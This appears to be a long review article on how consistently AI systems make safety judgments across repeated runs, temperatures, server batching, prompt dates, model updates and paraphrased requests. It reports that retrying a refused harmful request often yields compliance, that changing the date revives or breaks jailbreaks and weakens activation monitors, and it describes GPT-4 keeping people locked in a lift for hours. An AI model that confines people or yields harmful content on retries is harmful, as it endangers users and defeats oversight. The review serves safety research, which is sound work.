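# Consistency of AI Safety Judgments Across Near-Identical Situations and Over Time

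## What does it mean for a safety judgment to be consistent?

A safety judgment is an AI system's decision that a request or an action is safe or unsafe. The system may state the decision or show it by complying or refusing. Its judgments are consistent when it makes the same decision in situations that have no differences relevant to safety, such as when a user rewords a request or a robot's camera shows the same room half a second later. Consistency has become more important as companies let AI systems run commands, handle refunds and move robots. These systems judge safety many times within one task, and they often make each decision from scratch.

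Consistency is different from correctness, and it does not require that a verdict never change. It can be hard to tell a fault from a good reason for changing course, as one example shows. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift, under the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. A previous passenger has told the robot about a deadly virus and a government order that everyone stay where they are. A couple who seem to know nothing of this then ask for the lobby. GPT-4 could have kept the doors open and waited for them to step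 out, but it shut the doors and kept the lift where it was. According to the researchers' summary, GPT-4 released the couple when a later prompt mentioned that some time had passed, reasoning that longer confinement risked doing more harm than good.

In the dialogue in the same paper's appendix, however, GPT-4 keeps the doors shut after eight hours of shouting. After sixteen hours, the passengers have tried to pry the doors open and one of them is crying. GPT-4 still keeps the doors shut, adding only that the robot should use any available communication system to alert the building's management or the emergency services. The dialogue ends without a release.

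If the release did happen, the change of verdict could be justified, because the harm of being confined in a stopped lift grows by the hour and elapsed time is therefore a relevant fact. But that harm was predictable. When the doors closed, the robot already had every fact that later counted in favour of opening them, except how much time had passed. If the release was right, then, the mistake was in the first verdict, which should have carried a time limit from the start or never been given. The appendix version has the opposite fault, since the situation grew worse and the verdict didn't change. Neither version shows whether GPT-4 would have given the same first answer each time if the researchers had asked twenty times.

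### The systems that give the verdicts

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The sampling temperature controls how much chance enters the draw, because the software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If a model must answer with one of two words and gives "safe" a probability of 95% at temperature 1, the odds are 19 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 361 to 1, which raises the probability of "safe" to 99.7%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator used for the draws, so the same model and prompt can produce different answers with different seeds. Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical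 answers, as Ayyagari (2026) found in *Pinned and Still Unstable* when re-running four models on Google's cloud platform.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video along with text and answers in text, so it can judge a kitchen from a camera frame. An agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions. A guard is a model or program that checks an agent's proposed action and allows or blocks it. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a guard for robots that receives each proposed action with the camera image from just before it, and returns a type of risk and a specific hazard. Other guards read the whole record of a task after it ends, but being good at this does not make a guard good at judging single steps. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that one guard built for agents, AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, did better than the general model it was built on when judging whole records, but worse when judging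 individual actions. An LLM judge is a language model that labels another model's outputs, for example as safe or unsafe. Researchers rely on LLM judges because their tests produce thousands of answers. An apparent change of verdict can therefore come from the judge as well as from the model under test.

Unlike older safety devices, all of these systems in effect supplement their written rules with an unwritten one that they infer afresh each time. An engineer decided in advance that an ordinary lift's doors stay shut between floors, and the same inputs give the same result every time. Asimov's laws also stayed fixed throughout the GPT-4 dialogue, but their wording does not settle whether locking people in counts as harm, so GPT-4 had to work that out again at every prompt. He and colleagues make the same point about the instruction to "minimize harm". A model can read it narrowly, as physical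 harm only, or broadly, to include emotional and reputational harm, and it may switch between the two readings unpredictably.

Fresh inference can respond to a danger that the author of a fixed rule never thought of. Verdicts can also change under a fixed rule. If a robot arm must stop whenever a person stands within one metre, and its sensor alternates between readings of 0.99 and 1.01 metres, the arm will repeatedly stop and start. The margin of a case is its distance from the boundary between safe and unsafe, as the system scores it. When the margin is thin, a small change in the score can reverse the verdict of any rule with a sharp boundary.

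### When a change of verdict is a fault

A flip is a change of verdict between two near-identical situations, meaning situations that differ only in ways that should not change the verdict. The number of altered pixels or words does not determine whether the verdict should change. Suppose a household robot must decide whether it may leave a kitchen with a knife on the counter. Switching on a lamp changes nearly every pixel in the camera image but should not change the verdict. If a small child then walks in at the edge of the frame, few pixels change, yet the verdict should go from safe to unsafe. This change is justified, and a system that missed it would be dangerous even if its verdicts looked steady.

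If the child leaves the kitchen after a minute, the verdict should return to safe, so two changes in quick succession can both be right. They look like flicker, the repeated flipping of a verdict during one task, and an evaluator can tell the two apart only by checking what happened in the room. Now suppose that a vibrating appliance nudges the knife towards the edge of the counter by a millimetre per frame. No two neighbouring frames differ enough to justify a change of verdict, but the first and last frames do. Any system with only two verdicts must therefore switch somewhere between two frames that look the same. One such switch is unavoidable, but switching back and forth while the knife moves in a single direction is a fault.

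A careful study of consistency decides which differences should matter before it counts how often verdicts flip. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* for the written policies that LLM judges apply to agents. They kept the record of the agent's behaviour fixed and rewrote the policy. Changing "must not" to "is prohibited from" or moving an exception to the front of the policy preserves the meaning, while changing "must not" to "should avoid" weakens the duty. Three annotators certified each supposedly equivalent pair on six points: the force of the rule, its scope, its exceptions, the burden of proof, the default, and the implied threshold. Verdicts should stay the same when the policies are equivalent. When a lenient policy replaces a strict one, verdicts should change, almost always from unsafe to safe. This second test is needed because a judge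 that ignored the policy would pass the first.

Weng and colleagues also treat clear and ambiguous cases differently. They count it as a measurement failure when a judge changes its verdict on a clear case under an equivalent policy, but accept that some instability may reflect legitimate uncertainty when informed human annotators disagree about the case. This is a fair way to assess a measuring instrument, but ambiguity is a weaker excuse for inconsistency in a system that acts on its verdicts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine an airline's customer-service agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. Even if the request is borderline, customers with the same claim have received different treatment.

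A safety judgment can be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) use the term "brittle safety" for cases where a model keeps choosing a normally safe action after a factual update has made it harmful. For instance, leaving a running process alone is usually prudent, but not if the process is encrypting a company's file server. The researchers wrote 351 scenarios, each with and without such an update, and measured how often a model that chose the normally safe action without the update chose it again with the update. The average across twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 32.4%, compared with 15.1% on comparable pairs of commonsense questions. Failure to foresee the harm explains little of this. When the researchers asked three of the models directly what the old action would now lead to, the models predicted the harm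 correctly in 271 of 320 such cases.

This kind of persistence can be sensible when an update might be false. The test stipulates that the update is true, but in real situations that is often uncertain. In a run with seven of the models, they persisted 25.0% of the time on average under the standard prompt and 44.4% when the prompt described the update as unverified. The lift robot heard about the lockdown from a passing passenger, and it would have done better to be more reluctant to act on that report.

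Brittle safety also differs from a stale verdict, which was right when the system gave it but no longer fits the situation when the system uses it. If the robot judges the kitchen safe, the child comes in, and the robot leaves without reassessing, it is acting on a stale verdict. A brittle model is given the new fact and still repeats its earlier answer. Asking either system the same question again would not expose the problem, because repetition tests only whether the answers agree with each other. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that an agent can be consistent and still pursue goals that conflict with what its user intended.

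Disagreement between models is a separate matter from inconsistency within one model. Two models may each give the same verdict every time and still contradict each other. Nadeem, He and colleagues, in *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, report that for 20 of 56 written rules of conduct, the models they tested failed to reach consensus on more than half of the scenarios. Each of those models could still be entirely stable. The one direct check found no sign that disagreement on a panel points to the cases where verdicts are fragile. That check, *Thumb on the scale* (2026), studied AI-judged grading rather than safety. Over 378 rulings, it found a correlation of 0.02 between the spread among a panel's judges and whether the panel's ruling flipped. Ayyagari also separates disagreement between judges from instability within one judge, when testing LLM judges that rank other models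 by quality. Of 15 expected head-to-head results, 12 held in every re-run of the main judge, and only 8 held for every judge that evaluated them.

### Measuring consistency

The simplest example is a single case with two possible verdicts, judged in independent trials that each end in "safe" with probability p. Two trials disagree if the first ends in "safe" and the second in "unsafe", or the reverse. Each order has probability p(1−p), so the chance of disagreement is 2p(1−p). This is 9.5% when p is 0.95, and it peaks at 50% when p is 0.5.

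Weng and colleagues estimate this quantity by sending the identical prompt three times at temperature 0 and calculating the share of pairs that disagree. They subtract this baseline from the share of verdicts that change when a policy is reworded, and call the difference the excess flip rate. For example, if rewording changed 12% of verdicts and repetition alone changed 4%, the excess flip rate would be 8 percentage points. Without the subtraction, researchers would attribute some chance variation to the wording.

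Outcome consistency, the measure that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents, is (2p−1)². It comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1−p), which can be at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1−p), which equals (2p−1)². The score is thus 1 minus twice the chance that two trials disagree, so it runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for complete regularity. The refund agent, with three approvals in five, scores 0.04. Small samples flatter the system somewhat: over five runs, a pure coin toss would score 0.2 on average. Rabanser and colleagues apply the formula to success at a task, which is not quite the same as a safety verdict, because an agent that fails five times in five different ways counts as fully consistent. For safety, p has to be the share of one verdict. (The current formula corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint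 of their paper.)

The Safety Stability Index, which Larsen (2026) introduced in *The Instability of Safety*, is the share of a model's answers to a request that receive the most common verdict. Larsen sends each harmful request to a model 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, and an LLM judge labels each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. If a request gets 2 refusals, 11 partial compliances and 7 full compliances, its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen counts a request as unstable when its index is below 0.8 (fewer than 16 of the 20 answers get the same verdict). The index does not depend on which verdict is most common, so a model that fully complies with a harmful request all 20 times gets a perfect score.

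The flip rate is the share of test cases on which at least one flip occurs over a stated number of trials. It is the easiest of these measures to explain but also the easiest to misread, because it rises with the number of trials even when the system doesn't change. If a case is judged safe with probability p on each independent trial, all n judgments are safe with probability pⁿ and all n are unsafe with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one flip is therefore 1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ.

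| Chance p of the commoner verdict | Two trials disagree | Outcome consistency | A flip within 5 trials | Within 10 trials | Within 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 0.996 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.96 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 0.81 | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 0.36 | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

At p = 0.95, a study with 5 trials per case would report a flip rate of about 23%, and a study of the same system with 20 trials per case would report about 64%. A reader comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that the system in the second study was nearly three times as erratic.

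No conversion factor can fix this, because real test sets mix cases with different values of p. Suppose one model judges at random, with even odds, on one case in ten and always gives the same judgment on each of the others. A second model is slightly inconsistent on every case, with p at 0.974 throughout. For both models, two trials disagree on 5% of cases. But the first model's flip rate is about 9% over 5 trials and 10% over 20, while the second's rises from 12% to about 40%. The remedies might differ too, since someone could identify the first model's inconsistent cases and send them to a person, but the second model is equally inconsistent on every case.

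The flip rate also depends on the choice of labels. A system with three possible verdicts has more ways to change than a system with two, and Larsen's average flip rate of 24.9% falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Larsen's 20 trials also pool four temperatures, so p shifts from one group of trials to the next and the formula holds only roughly. A flip rate therefore means little without the number of trials, the temperatures and the list of labels. Instead of a single figure, Ayyagari recommends reporting both the share of items on which a judge ever changes its verdict and how much its verdicts vary on those items.

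## How often does a model change its verdict on the same request?

The simplest test of consistency is to send a model the same request again. If the verdict changes, the cause is something other than the user's words, which may be random token sampling, server load, a date that software adds to the prompt, or a new version of the model under an old name. Researchers have studied all four, mostly in small open models, and found that the share of verdicts that change ranges from about 1 in 600 to more than 1 in 4. The share varies because the studies test different causes and count changes in different ways.

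### Different seeds and temperatures

Larsen (December 2025, revised October 2026) collected 20 answers from each of four open models to each of 876 harmful requests from two public test sets. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and Google's Gemma 3 12B ("8B" means 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all 70,080 answers. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the 20 answers for 18% to 28% of requests.

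Higher temperatures generally produced more flips. The table gives the flip rate over five seeds at each temperature, and then over all 20 answers.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
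| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Flips tend to recur on the same requests. If every request were equally likely to flip at a given temperature, Llama's four flip rates would combine so that about 48% of requests changed label at least once over all 20 answers. The actual figure was 27.3%, and the rest got the same label all 20 times.

Many of the unstable requests concern copyright. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 that asked for copyrighted material. On average, the most common label covered only 57% of the answers to these, and 100 of the 112 fell below the stability threshold of 0.8. Of the 118 requests about hacking, 22% were unstable. For the 15 requests about self-harm, the most common label covered 99% of the answers, and none fell below the threshold. These counts are rough, since the unstable requests in these three categories add up to more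 than the study reports for any single model, but the contrast is still large enough to matter. Much of the overall rate of a quarter comes from requests to reproduce text, so it is a poor guide to how often requests about self-harm will flip.

Larsen also tested how far an evaluator can trust a single answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer drawn at random matched the majority label of all 20 answers in 92.5% of cases. The majority of three answers matched it in 95.1%, and the majority of ten in 97.8%. With the temperature fixed, a single answer matched the majority of five in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate how well small samples match the majority, because the drawn answers also count toward it.

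A majority is also a poor reference point for safety. If a model refuses a request 17 times and gives full instructions three times, its majority verdict is a refusal, but a user who keeps asking will get the instructions. Larsen found that the model fully complied at least once in 454 model-request pairs, about 13% of the total. For the median pair, a user would need two attempts on average to get a compliant answer.

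All four models are small by commercial standards. Larsen leaves open whether models with 70 billion parameters or more are steadier.

### False flips from the judge

Errors by an LLM judge usually raise the measured flip rate. Suppose a model refuses a request all 20 times and the judge mislabels 1% of refusals at random. The chance of at least one wrong label among the 20 is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. A judge with 99% accuracy could therefore give a perfectly steady model about the same flip rate as Gemma's. If the judge makes the same mistake on every answer to a request, it adds no false flip, because the 20 labels still agree. Errors can also hide a real flip by giving a refusal and a compliant answer the same label. But the models in this study refused most of the requests, so there were more opportunities for false flips than for hidden ones.

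Larsen measured part of the judge's effect by finding requests to which a model gave exactly the same text five times at temperature 0, so that any disagreement among the five labels must come from the judge. The labels disagreed on one of the 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and on nine of the 154 (5.8%) for Qwen 2.5 7B. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other 722 requests, it would have produced about 50 flips in total by itself, although Larsen's data cannot confirm that it was. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to its inconsistency.

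The measured flip rate also depends on the judge. Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 32% when a larger Llama model labelled its answers and 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku did. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B together, the rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed. Larsen warns against attributing the whole drop to judge error, because the filter also removes answers that really were borderline.

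### Failures in sustained use

Twenty answers can show that a verdict is unstable, but they are too few to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from engineering, where a component is run under stress to learn how often it fails. The study used 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. It ran each prompt 100 times on each of four models at temperature 0, and fewer times at higher temperatures. The models were OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o and open GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B, and Google's Gemma 3N E4B.

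At temperature 0, the expected number of failures per 100,000 requests was about 19,500 for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. These failures include incoherent text and any reply to a harmful prompt that does not explicitly refuse, even if the reply contains nothing dangerous. Counting only harmful answers reduces the figures to about 5,400 for Gemma and 1,300 for GPT-OSS. Most of Gemma's other failures were replies without an explicit refusal, while most of GPT-OSS's were incoherent. The prompts came from a safety test, so ordinary traffic would produce far fewer failures.

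A failure rate is also different from a flip rate, because a model that fails on the same prompt all 100 times adds 100 failures and no flips. Temperature clearly affected Larsen's flip rates but made little difference to the failure rates of GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

Broadwater argues that ordinary benchmarks miss many of these failures because they take so few samples. If a model fails on 1% of its answers to a prompt, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 3% with three answers and 63% with 100. More samples therefore reveal more of the prompts that can produce a failure, but they do not change the expected average score. With three answers per prompt, and half credit for a reply that neither refuses nor does harm, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. Under the same scoring rule, the labels from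 the 100-answer test imply about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, so something other than the number of samples must differ between the two tests.

A companion paper, Broadwater (2026), *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, describes the same method and models and repeats the preliminary test's results, although it gives the number of prompts as about 225. It should not count as independent confirmation. It adds that failures were highly concentrated. With three answers per prompt, 81.7% of model-prompt pairs had no failures, while several prompts failed every time. Models also alternated between refusing and complying on some prompts under fixed settings, but the paper does not report how many.

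GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is the only large commercial model in any of these repeated-sampling studies, so the rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Qwen 2.5 7B's text varied between runs on more than four-fifths of Larsen's requests, even at temperature 0, where the software picks tokens by score alone and chance should play no part. The text probably varied because the scores can change slightly from one run to the next.

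Computers keep a fixed number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real machines keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts that it works on at the same time.

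The scores a model gives to possible next tokens can depend on how busy the server is. To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which can slightly change the scores for the same prompt. This usually has no visible effect. But when two tokens are nearly tied for first place, a tiny difference can decide which one comes next, and the response continues from there. If one token opens a refusal and the other opens a helpful reply, the verdict can change.

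*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, addressed the general problem of models giving different outputs for the same input. Kadadekar (2026) studied how batch size, the number of requests processed together, affects refusals in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The main experiment ran three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature 0 and varied the batch size from 1 to 32. The models answered both safety prompts and, for comparison, ordinary test questions. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for labels on ordinary questions.

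Most of the apparent flips were scoring errors. Kadadekar read 63 of them and judged only 17 to be real changes of behaviour. In many of the others, the model had refused both times in different words and the scoring software had missed one of the refusals. The corrected flip rate was about 0.16%. This figure is also approximate because only one person checked the flips, but it shows how much automatic scoring can overstate the flip rate when real flips are rare.

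A larger comparison covered 15 models, whose flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39%. Here batching did not affect safety answers more than ordinary ones. The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often its text changed at all when the batch size changed (correlation 0.91). The type of safety training had no detectable link to the flip rate. Flips from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81, so batching did not systematically make these models less safe. All scoring was automatic, so the higher rates may include many false flips.

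Kadadekar then tested the cause by re-running 55 cases that had appeared to flip. With the standard version of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, 22 flipped again. None flipped, and none of the text changed, with a setting that keeps the calculations the same whatever the batch size. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least for these three small models on one type of GPU.

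In a separate experiment, Kadadekar varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect, but the experiment could not have detected a change smaller than about 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 flips, 28 went from safe to unsafe. That imbalance deserves a follow-up, especially because Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch.

Larsen's flip rates at temperature 0, between 5% and 12%, are at least 30 times Kadadekar's corrected rate. Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies counted flips. Larsen counted a request as flipped if any of five answers got a different label, allowed three possible labels, and included many requests about copyright. Kadadekar compared answers between batch conditions and removed false flips by hand. Kadadekar's figure is more relevant to an operator who wants to know how often server load alone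 reverses a refusal, although it comes from even smaller models.

### The date in the prompt

A prompt can also change without anyone editing it. Before a model receives a conversation, code called a chat template arranges the messages and adds hidden text. The templates of many recent open models, including ones from Meta, Mistral and IBM, insert a date, almost always the current one. Someone who runs the same test on Monday and Tuesday may therefore send two different prompts.

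In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured the effect of the date on six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They set the temperature to 0 and kept everything except the date fixed, including the batch size. Each model then gave exactly the same text whenever the date was the same, so any difference in output between two dates came from the date.

They began with ordinary questions on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3%, about as many as reducing the batch size from 32 to 8. The overall scores moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points, because most of the changes cancelled out.

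The date affected safety results too. The researchers retested 786 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. All 786 worked again with that date. With eight other dates, chosen at random from 2024 to 2026, between 67.9% and 84.9% worked, depending on the date. More than half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, 84% to 90% of 472 jailbreaks kept working.

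The researchers tested only jailbreaks that had worked on 26 April, so changing the date could lower the count but not raise it. Jailbreaks that failed on 26 April might have worked on another date, but the test left them out. These figures therefore don't show that the other dates made the model safer.

Results for harmless requests were much steadier. Zahran and colleagues gave the models 100 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, to test for needless refusals. No date from 2024 to 2026 produced a statistically significant change in any model's over-refusal rate. On new dates, the four non-reasoning models still answered 97% to 100% of the safe prompts they had answered on the baseline date. For the two reasoning models, a new date flipped 10% to 14% of outcomes, but changing the order of the batch alone flipped 8% to 9%, so the date added little. With only 100 safe prompts, the test could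 have missed a small effect. Dates far outside the normal range had a large effect: Llama 3.2 3B refused 6% of the safe prompts on the baseline date and 18% to 22% when the date was in a year such as 1963.

The researchers also tested monitors that read a model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. They trained the monitors on Llama 3.2 3B with a single date. With certain dates in mid-December and mid-January, the monitors missed between 3.7% and 4.4% of harmful prompts, up from 2.4%. A monitor of this kind can therefore become less reliable for a few days even if its settings don't change.

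Evaluators can avoid the problem by fixing the date and reporting which one they used. None of the 11 common evaluation tools the researchers examined did so by default. An assistant in everyday use can't easily be given a fixed date, because it often needs to know the current one.

### New releases and unchanged names

Over longer periods, companies replace their models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models and their successors on the same 726 prompts, half of them with images. Professional testers wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers, and people rather than an LLM judge rated the results. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

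| Older model | Attacks that succeeded | Newer model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | Pixtral Large | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | Qwen Omni | 34% |

The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often than their predecessors, which may explain part of their increase. The raters are another possible explanation. Ford and colleagues used 17 of them for the older models and 12 for the newer ones, and people differ in what they consider harmful. The statistical analysis allows for this, but its margins of error are about four times as wide for the newer models as for the older ones. (The main text of the paper also gives lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models than its appendix does. The table here follows the appendix, which matches the increases that the authors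 report.)

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found more stability. They tested 21 open models and concluded that models in the same family behave alike across generations. Between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and compliance with harmful prompts stayed below 0.12%. These figures come from a hate speech test, whereas Ford and colleagues used prompts that skilled attackers had written to defeat refusals. A model family could easily be steady on the first kind and not on the second. The families also had too few generations for a firm statistical result. Similar averages don't show that two generations refuse the same prompts, since individual changes can cancel out, as they did in the date study.

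A change in a model's behavior is harder for users to notice when the name stays the same than when GPT-4o becomes GPT-5. In an early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their tasks included sensitive and dangerous questions, but their best-known example is that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June.

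Such comparisons need a baseline, because a model's answers can differ between runs even when nobody has updated it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the example of a study in which the rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Without two runs of the same version, nobody can tell whether that is a real change. Chen and colleagues did compare runs of the same version, and Kaplan reports that they disagreed on 2.8% of questions in one case and 7.0% in the other. A fall of 33 percentage points is far larger than either figure, but many reported changes in safety are much smaller.

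*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a very large change between August and October 2025 in gpt-5-chat-latest, a ChatGPT-5 model that OpenAI offers to developers. OpenAI can attach that name to an updated version at any time. In 14 long conversations, another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and GPT-5 graded the replies. In August, harmful behaviour such as encouraging a delusion outweighed helpful behaviour such as disagreeing by about ten to one. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

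ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both months, so a difference in the testing probably did not cause the reversal. But fourteen conversations are a small sample, and the comparison lacks the baseline that Kaplan recommends. It also measures the tone and content of long conversations rather than single decisions to refuse or comply.

Some changes of this kind are improvements rather than faults. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. On topics such as physical violence, the rate of attempts was about 50 percentage points lower in the June 2025 version than in the March and May versions. But Google phased out the older versions as it released new ones, so anyone who had tested an earlier version had to repeat the tests on the new one.

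Even without an update, a model's behaviour can depend on how people access it. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the developer interface, which most researchers use for testing. Behaviour can also depend on settings. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice that was partly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model answered like one trained only on correct advice if its reasoning was on. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, which could change the verdicts of a model that had passed its safety tests.

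## How much does rewording a request change the verdict?

A model that gives consistent verdicts on a repeated prompt may still treat two people differently if they ask for the same thing in different words. In the studies that allow a rough comparison, two phrasings of the same request got different verdicts in about 4% to 15% of cases. Part of that difference is variation that appears even when the prompt doesn't change, which few of the researchers measured by also repeating the original wording. Some rewordings have much larger effects, and so does rewording the instructions for an LLM judge.

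### How a paraphrase test works

Researchers use a language model to rewrite each request several times. They remove rewrites that change the meaning, give the rest to the model they are testing, and count how often its verdict differs between versions. Removing the bad rewrites is hard, and even a few can distort the result. If 5% of rewrites deserve a different verdict, a request with five rewrites has a 23% chance of including at least one of them. A model that judged every version correctly would appear inconsistent on almost a quarter of the requests.

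*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) separates paraphrase from real change with three levels of rewriting. Level 1 changes only the words and keeps every entity, event and action. Level 2 may drop one of these elements, and level 3 may drop any number. Dropping even one can make a harmless request look suspicious. For example, "How do I unlock a car for its owner?" could come from a thief once "for its owner" is removed.

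Most researchers check automatically that a reworded request keeps its meaning. One method uses a sentence encoder, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. Texts on the same subject can score high while asking for different things, so a low threshold accepts some rewordings that change the meaning. The test then counts any resulting change of verdict as a flip.

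Another method is to ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) did this in *Guarding the Meaning* when testing guards on reworded answers, and used one small model both to write the paraphrases and to check them. When they tested the checker on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had been rated very similar. The paraphrases the checker accepted in the study were probably better than that, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were very similar to begin with. If 90% of the candidate paraphrases had been good, the same error rates would have left a set that was about 98% good.

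Some of the published examples are not paraphrases. Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model, gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 separates unsafe from safe. The two requests differ in meaning because the second lets authorised people in, and it also sounds like routine security advice.

Human checks are more convincing but usually cover only a sample. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two people reviewed 100 rewritten moral dilemmas. Both found that every rewrite kept the central conflict, and 94% passed all five checks, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording.

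Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, relied instead on indirect evidence that their paraphrases preserved the questions' meaning. They had a model rewrite about 53,000 multiple-choice questions on science, reading and general knowledge, five times each. On average, the 34 models they tested gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the test. The number of different answers rose steadily as the researchers added paraphrases, and they took this as a sign that the paraphrases were sound. However, the number would also rise if some paraphrases had changed the question.

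### Harmless requests that look harmful

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied needless refusals. They built ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Each cluster in the set contains one of 2,000 original prompts and its five rewrites. A rewrite needed a cosine similarity of only 0.60 with its original, which is a loose standard, especially since one rewriting method was to soften or harden risky-sounding keywords.

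A model's overall refusal rate can't show whether it treats the prompts in a cluster alike. Suppose a model refuses 5% of 10,000 harmless prompts, which form 2,000 clusters of five. Those 500 refusals might cover every prompt in 100 clusters, which would be overcautious but consistent. Or they might fall in 500 different clusters, one in each, so that the model gives inconsistent verdicts in a quarter of all clusters.

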